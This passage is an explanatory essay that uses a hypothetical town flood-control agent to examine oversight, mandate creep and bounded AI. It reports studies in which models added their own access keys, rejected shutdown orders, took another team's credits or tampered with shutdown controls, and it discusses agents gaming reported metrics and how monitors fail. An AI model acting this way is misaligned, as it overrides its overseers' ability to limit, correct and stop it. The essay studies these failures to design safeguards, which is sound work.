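Nobody appears to have published such a test for an agent that serves a community. A good result would still apply mainly to drainage, because the same agent might treat outsiders differently when deciding how carefully to read their letters.

### Looking inside the model

As of 2026, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can help with parts of checking an agent's concern. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether the model's internal activity encodes which town a claimant lives in. They can then alter that activity and see whether the decision changes. A change is better evidence that the town affects the decision than the agent's own explanation. Researchers also use these methods to look for signs that a model recognises a test.

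None of these methods can yet produce a figure such as 0.2 for the weight on Downford. A model may represent a claimant's town only to write the address correctly. If a probe finds nothing, the model may still use the information in a form that the probe misses. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. Upford could give an auditor that access if it ran a model with downloadable weights on its own machine. For now, the results would be most useful for suggesting which matched pairs to try next.

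### Who should check

An agent can behave well for six weeks while holding dangerous permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore recommends examining both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible. Suppose the log shows that Upford's agent twice tried to open the sluice gate and the checker blocked it. The enforcement worked, but the agent needs attention. If the agent never tried, but its login would have opened the gate, the enforcement is broken. Neither case causes damage, so an auditor who looked only for damage would miss both problems.

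The search for possible effects should cover combinations of permitted actions as well as single calls. For example, someone should review six weeks of orders to Hale Drainage together and ask what the firm could infer about a household from them, even if each order looks innocent on its own.

Upford's residents are well placed to notice a street the agent left wet or a caravan park it never contacted. But they benefit from fast pumping, so few will complain about it. Downford's residents have the opposite incentive, and they will already have the published pump records, their own gauge and the hourly hashes. But they should not read Upford's medical files, and they may blame the pumps for a natural surge.

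An independent auditor could read the confidential files and run the replays and matched pairs. But if Upford alone chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to please Upford. The two councils should appoint one jointly, share the fee, and keep the test cases from whoever built the agent. Checking the policy itself doesn't require an auditor. If Upford publishes its rules and the format of its records, anyone in Downford with a laptop can run the solver.

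## Keeping the mandate from growing

On 12 March, two days before the agent's mandate ends, the river rises again. Residents of Mill Street, whose cellars have been dry for a month, sign a petition to keep the agent. A councillor suggests that it could also take on housing repairs and school transport, since it handles claims so well. Even if the agent has obeyed every limit for six weeks, its mandate is now likely to grow.

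### How a mandate grows

The councillor's proposal is a formal extension, in which the council openly adds tasks because the agent has been useful. Each addition may be sensible, but people compare each version of the mandate with the last one. If every six-week renewal raised the agent's budget by a tenth, eight renewals would more than double it within a year (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), without a vote to double it. The council should therefore compare each proposal with the original mandate.

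An agent can also gain power while its mandate stays the same. By week six, Hale Drainage gets most of its income from the agent's orders, the duty engineer hasn't run the pumps by hand since early February, and the only complete map of wet cellars is in the agent's files. The council can still switch the agent off, but doing so would be far more disruptive than in week one. Civic AI's guidance warns about this build-up of leverage. The checker can't detect it, because the policy allows every call the agent makes.

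Finally, the agent may seek a wider scope because that would help it reach its goal. More pumps, more money and a longer term would all help to keep Mill Street dry. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, serve almost any final goal, so capable agents will tend to pursue them. This could happen even if the agent has no fear of being switched off. In week five, for example, it might order a ten-week drainage scheme that nobody else knows how to supervise, which would give the community a reason to keep it running.

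Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for such behaviour by having seven models administer a Linux computer. They gave the models 2,800 tasks in all, ten per conversation. The legitimate method was always sufficient, but the agent could also gain something extra. For example, while setting up remote login, it could add its own key to keep its access. Another model judged the runs and flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The rate ranged from zero to 5.6 percent across models. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer.

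Some of this behavior came from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions. This is less worrying than taking extra access, but an Upford agent that started on later items on the council's agenda without instructions would still be working outside its mandate.

More often, some models refused to stop. During the runs, Azarm and colleagues sent an order to abandon the task, along with the security code the agent had been told to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these orders and GPT-5.2 about 40 percent, mostly because they took the message for a forgery. The suspicion has some basis, since developers train models to distrust planted commands. Still, Upford shouldn't rely on a message to end its agent's term, whereas cancelling the login works whether or not the agent believes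 the council.

### What each counter-measure stops

| Counter-measure in Upford | What it stops | What can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset: permission to start pumps and place orders ends at 18:00 on 14 March | The agent carrying on because nobody decided otherwise | A council that renews out of habit |
| Fresh consent: every new task needs a vote | Tasks that accumulate without a decision | Voters who know only the agent's account of its work |
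| Cap on computing | Extra copies of the agent, or far more elaborate planning | A more efficient model that does more with the same allowance |
| Cap on audience: claimants, the engineer and two firms | The agent becoming the town's news service, or campaigning for its own renewal | Influence over the few people it may write to |
| Cap on retention: 90 days for claims | A growing file on every household | Copies that other people hold |
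| One budget for the agent and its sub-agents | Growth by delegation | A single oversized request |
| Permissions that can only shrink during a task | An agent that talks its way into more access halfway through | Permissions that were too broad at the start |
| Handover drill | Dependence on the agent | A drill on a dry night that is easier than a real flood |

The budget rule comes from an incident that Ye and Tan (2026) describe in *Agent Contracts*. In late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, skills, resources, duration, success criteria and termination conditions. An active contract ends only if the agent succeeds, exceeds a limit or runs out of time, or if the contract is cancelled.

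An agent that delegates work must pay for it from its own allowance. If *B* is the total budget and *c*ⱼ is what agent *j* uses, then:

Σⱼ *c*ⱼ ≤ *B*

Suppose Upford's agent has 100,000 tokens, holds back a tenth as a reserve, and divides the rest equally among three helpers, so each gets 30,000. If one helper finishes after using 20,000, the remaining 10,000 goes back into the pool. If the agent used ten helpers instead of three, they would share the same 90,000 tokens.

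In 50 trials with three agents, total use never exceeded the shared budget. But one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count a request's tokens only after the model has finished, so it can block the next request but not shorten the current one. Upford can enforce a spending limit more strictly, because the checker has the price of a work order before it goes out.

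Ye and Tan also ran 70 programming problems with and without contracts. The contracts cut average token use by 90 percent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, centres on permissions that can only shrink. For example, if the agent asks for a claimant's medical details, the software withholds them until every enforcement point has removed the agent's ability to write to anyone outside the council. The agent can't regain that ability during the task. If it needs to, somebody must authorise a new task. Macaroons apply the same principle to credentials that one agent passes to another.

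Under this design, logs can justify wider permissions for future tasks but never for the current one. Even for future tasks, Silverlock warns against treating repeated refusals as evidence of need, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. For example, forty attempts to start the fifth pump don't show that the agent should be allowed to start it. Silverlock also acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless work, but reports no tests measuring how much.

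Handover drills address leverage, which the other measures barely affect. Civic AI recommends two a year, so an agent running for six weeks should have one around week three. The council would switch the agent off one evening, give the agent's maps and records to the engineer, and time how long the staff take to get pumps, claims and orders running again. If that takes six hours and the cellars flood in two, the council can't safely switch the agent off. Civic AI also separates the public duty from the software that performs it, so Upford must still drain its streets after the agent has gone.

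### The flood in week six

Under the policy as written, the agent can still stop pumps after 18:00 on 14 March but can't start them. If the water reaches Mill Street at 19:00, the engineer will have to start them. If the staff have drilled well for this, they could take over and the mandate could end on time. Otherwise, the council must choose between letting cellars flood and hurriedly extending the mandate, and it will probably sign whatever extension the supplier proposes.

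It would be better to write an emergency renewal into the mandate in week one. For example, three named councillors could extend the term by seven days, at most twice, if the gauge in the hills passes a set level. The limits on pumps, firms and spending would stay the same or tighten. Downford would get notice and a chance to object. After the second extension, the council would have to write a new mandate from scratch. School transport would need its own mandate in any case, and preferably its own agent with no access to the pumps.

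The petition deserves a hearing, but it is weak evidence that the agent should stay. Its signatories can see their own dry cellars but not the kitchens in Downford. If they have learned about the agent mainly from its weekly messages, their consent also isn't independent of it. The council should publish its auditor's figures before the vote and keep the agent from writing to residents about renewal. People can also become attached to a system they have built, so Civic AI calls for limited terms for the humans in charge as well as for the software.

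The agent itself may behave differently as its time runs out. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks, several of them similar to Upford's week six. In one task, a service was about to run out of money, and in another, the agent had to finish an analysis before its machine was shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a useful shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or tampering with the shutdown controls. The researchers varied conditions such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut and whether the official procedure worked.

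The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. They took it in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the official procedure was open, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure was blocked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When a task was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

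The risk in Upford may therefore be greatest when the agent runs out of permitted options, even if the flood was worse the night before. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18. That supports a fairly easy precaution: the mandate can include an acceptable way to fail. If a cellar is still wet at the deadline, the agent gives the engineer the address and stops. The checker should also refuse any work order with a completion date after 14 March, which would rule out the ten-week drainage scheme.

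### Limiting what the agent is able to do

All these measures leave the model's abilities intact. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026), Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should limit abilities too, by building large systems from many deliberately limited agents instead of making one agent ever more general. A limited agent can still be excellent at its job, as a calculator is at arithmetic. Limits can apply to what an agent observes, remembers, computes or does.

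Upford already has a reason to separate the agent that ranks claims from the one that orders repairs, and it could give the water forecasts to a third. No single agent would then be able to do all three of the things that together make data theft easy: hold private files, read messages from strangers and write to the outside world. It would also be easier to spot an agent's mandate growing, because if the forecasting agent started asking for contractors' prices, the request would have to go through a channel that the council can read.

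Hyland and colleagues present an argument without experiments of their own, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. Coordination can use up whatever specialisation saves. Narrow agents can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and a group of them may behave in ways nobody could predict from its members. The agent that assigns the work can become the all-powerful system the design was meant to avoid, so it needs limits as well. Designers also cannot always separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Upford's agent needs hydraulics to work out how to dry a cellar, and it can use the same knowledge to work out what opening the sluice gate would achieve.

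Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, try to apply least privilege inside a single model. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying by large matrices. They replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*, and let the operator choose how much of the product to use:

*W*(*g*) = **b**₁**a**₁ + **b**₂**a**₂ + … + **b**_g **a**_g

Here **b**ᵢ is the *i*th column of *B*, **a**ᵢ is the *i*th row of *A*, and *g* is the privilege level. Lowering *g* removes terms from the sum, so the model can perform fewer computations, and raising *g* restores them. Rauba and colleagues train the model further so it still works at low levels. Software can then start each request at a low level and raise the level only if the model's answer seems uncertain.

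At moderate levels, a model called Pythia-1B still solved easy bracket-matching problems but became less accurate on hard ones. In another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers found settings that reduced accuracy in chemistry and biology but left other subjects largely unharmed. The method requires extra training, with repeated attempts when the first level proves too low, and the operator needs access to the model's weights.

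Both models are very small by current standards, and Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompts or further training might recover what they suppressed. The method might one day give Upford a relief agent with almost no skill at chemistry. It would be much harder to remove an agent's ability to misuse the Mill Street pumps while keeping its ability to run them.

### Can bounded agents last?

So far the council has been able to decide how bounded its agent should be. Some critics doubt that such decisions can hold for long. In 2025 Tang presented the idea of kamis on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of advanced AI, and then published a conversation with one of the critics, who writes as plex and has worked in AI safety for about a decade. The critics' case comes down to three premises:

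1. A sufficiently capable system tends towards unlimited pursuit of its goals, even if its designers meant it to be bounded.
2. Less bounded systems gain more money and influence than bounded ones.
3. Nobody can detect and punish the less bounded systems reliably enough to cancel that advantage.

If all three hold, unbounded systems end up in control, and the bounded ones no longer matter, nor do the people they serve. Tang concedes much of this, including that an agent that maximises will by default beat one that stops at "enough", but replies that people can change the conditions that make this the default.

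**The pull towards unlimited goals.** The first premise relies on instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that its defenders often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter to Thorstad too. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments, including the mathematical ones, fail to establish the third and strongest claim. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that the worry survives criticisms of instrumental convergence, but that these criticisms change what its defenders have to show by evidence.

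The evidence so far suggests that the pull is real but weak. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took permitted shortcuts 7.6 percentage points more often when the shortcuts were useful than when they weren't. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. That counts against the premise as a description of these models. It is much weaker evidence about plex's main concern, a system able to redesign itself, because the tasks were short and nothing carried over from one to the next. Azarm and colleagues call for tests that last days or weeks.

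Thorstad's argument is also less reassuring to a council than to a philosopher worried about extinction, because an agent that sought only a fifth pump and another month would not threaten humanity but would still break its mandate.

In the conversation, plex argues that companies earn more the less they restrict their AI systems, and that many customers would happily tell an agent to build them a billion-dollar business. Another critic on the forum compares unbounded agents to ambitious people, who tend to have the most impact. But Tang expects steerable systems to offer better returns, because buyers want to stay in control.

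Neither side gives figures. Research on permissions and data controls shows that some safeguards prevent an agent from completing a large share of its tasks and others almost none, so the size of the advantage depends on the safeguard. The simulations by Willis and colleagues, in which users copied whoever was doing better, support the critics' view when the population is large.

But a town's agent doesn't compete for everything. A rival agent, however capable, can't run the Mill Street pumps unless the council gives it a login. Competition would affect Upford in other ways. Voters might envy a town whose agent does more, or an agent with no limits on its mandate might book every drainage crew in the valley.

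**Detection and punishment.** A rough calculation shows how much depends on the third premise. Suppose less bounded systems start with 1 percent of all resources and gain 5 percent on the bounded ones every month. They will hold half of everything after about 94 months, or nearly eight years. Now suppose that inspectors catch a fraction *d* of them each month and confiscate a fraction *f* of what those systems hold. On average, the advantage disappears if:

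1.05 × (1 − *df*) ≤ 1

This requires *df* to be at least 0.048. If inspectors catch half the offenders, a penalty of about 10 percent is enough, but if they catch one in fifty, even taking everything would not be enough.

In these terms, plex expects *d* to be low, because boundedness is a matter of degree and a small departure is easier to hide than to find. Tang hopes to shrink the 5 percent by speeding up defensive technology until attacking others is no longer worthwhile, and to have the larger players police the rest.

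Detection works fairly well when an agent's owner cooperates. The judge in *SysAdmin* caught all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but it could read the full transcripts, which a rival is unlikely to supply. Investigators still struggle to trace an agent whose owner wants to hide. Whether defence can be made stronger than attack also depends on what people are defending. Software can protect Downford's passwords but can't hold back water from upstream. The valve at the storage basin does favour defence, because the two towns chose to include it in their treaty.

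Tang's historical example is Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, set deadlines before substitutes were commercially ready, which pushed companies to develop them. In reply, plex argues that the substitutes turned out to be cheap, and that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI. The example shows that rules can reverse a market incentive, but not that bounded systems would win on their merits, since the phase-out took a binding treaty. Because plex also accepts that boundedness could last if a common authority enforced it, the example is closer to plex's position than it first appears.

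The calculation assumes there is time to punish. If one system could seize decisive control in a single step, later penalties would be useless, and plex thinks rapid self-improvement might make this possible. plex also describes a slower loss of control, in which people hand over one convenient decision after another until they have little influence left. Tang would counter this with public measures that show where results are drifting from what people want, but plex objects that a powerful enough system would learn to produce good figures while things got worse.

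Upford could face a small version of this if its agent reported fewer wet cellars each week because people had given up filing claims. A handover drill is harder to game, since it tests whether the engineer can get the pumps running that night without the agent. But the drill protects Upford only from its own agent, and the critics worry mostly about agents that belong to others.
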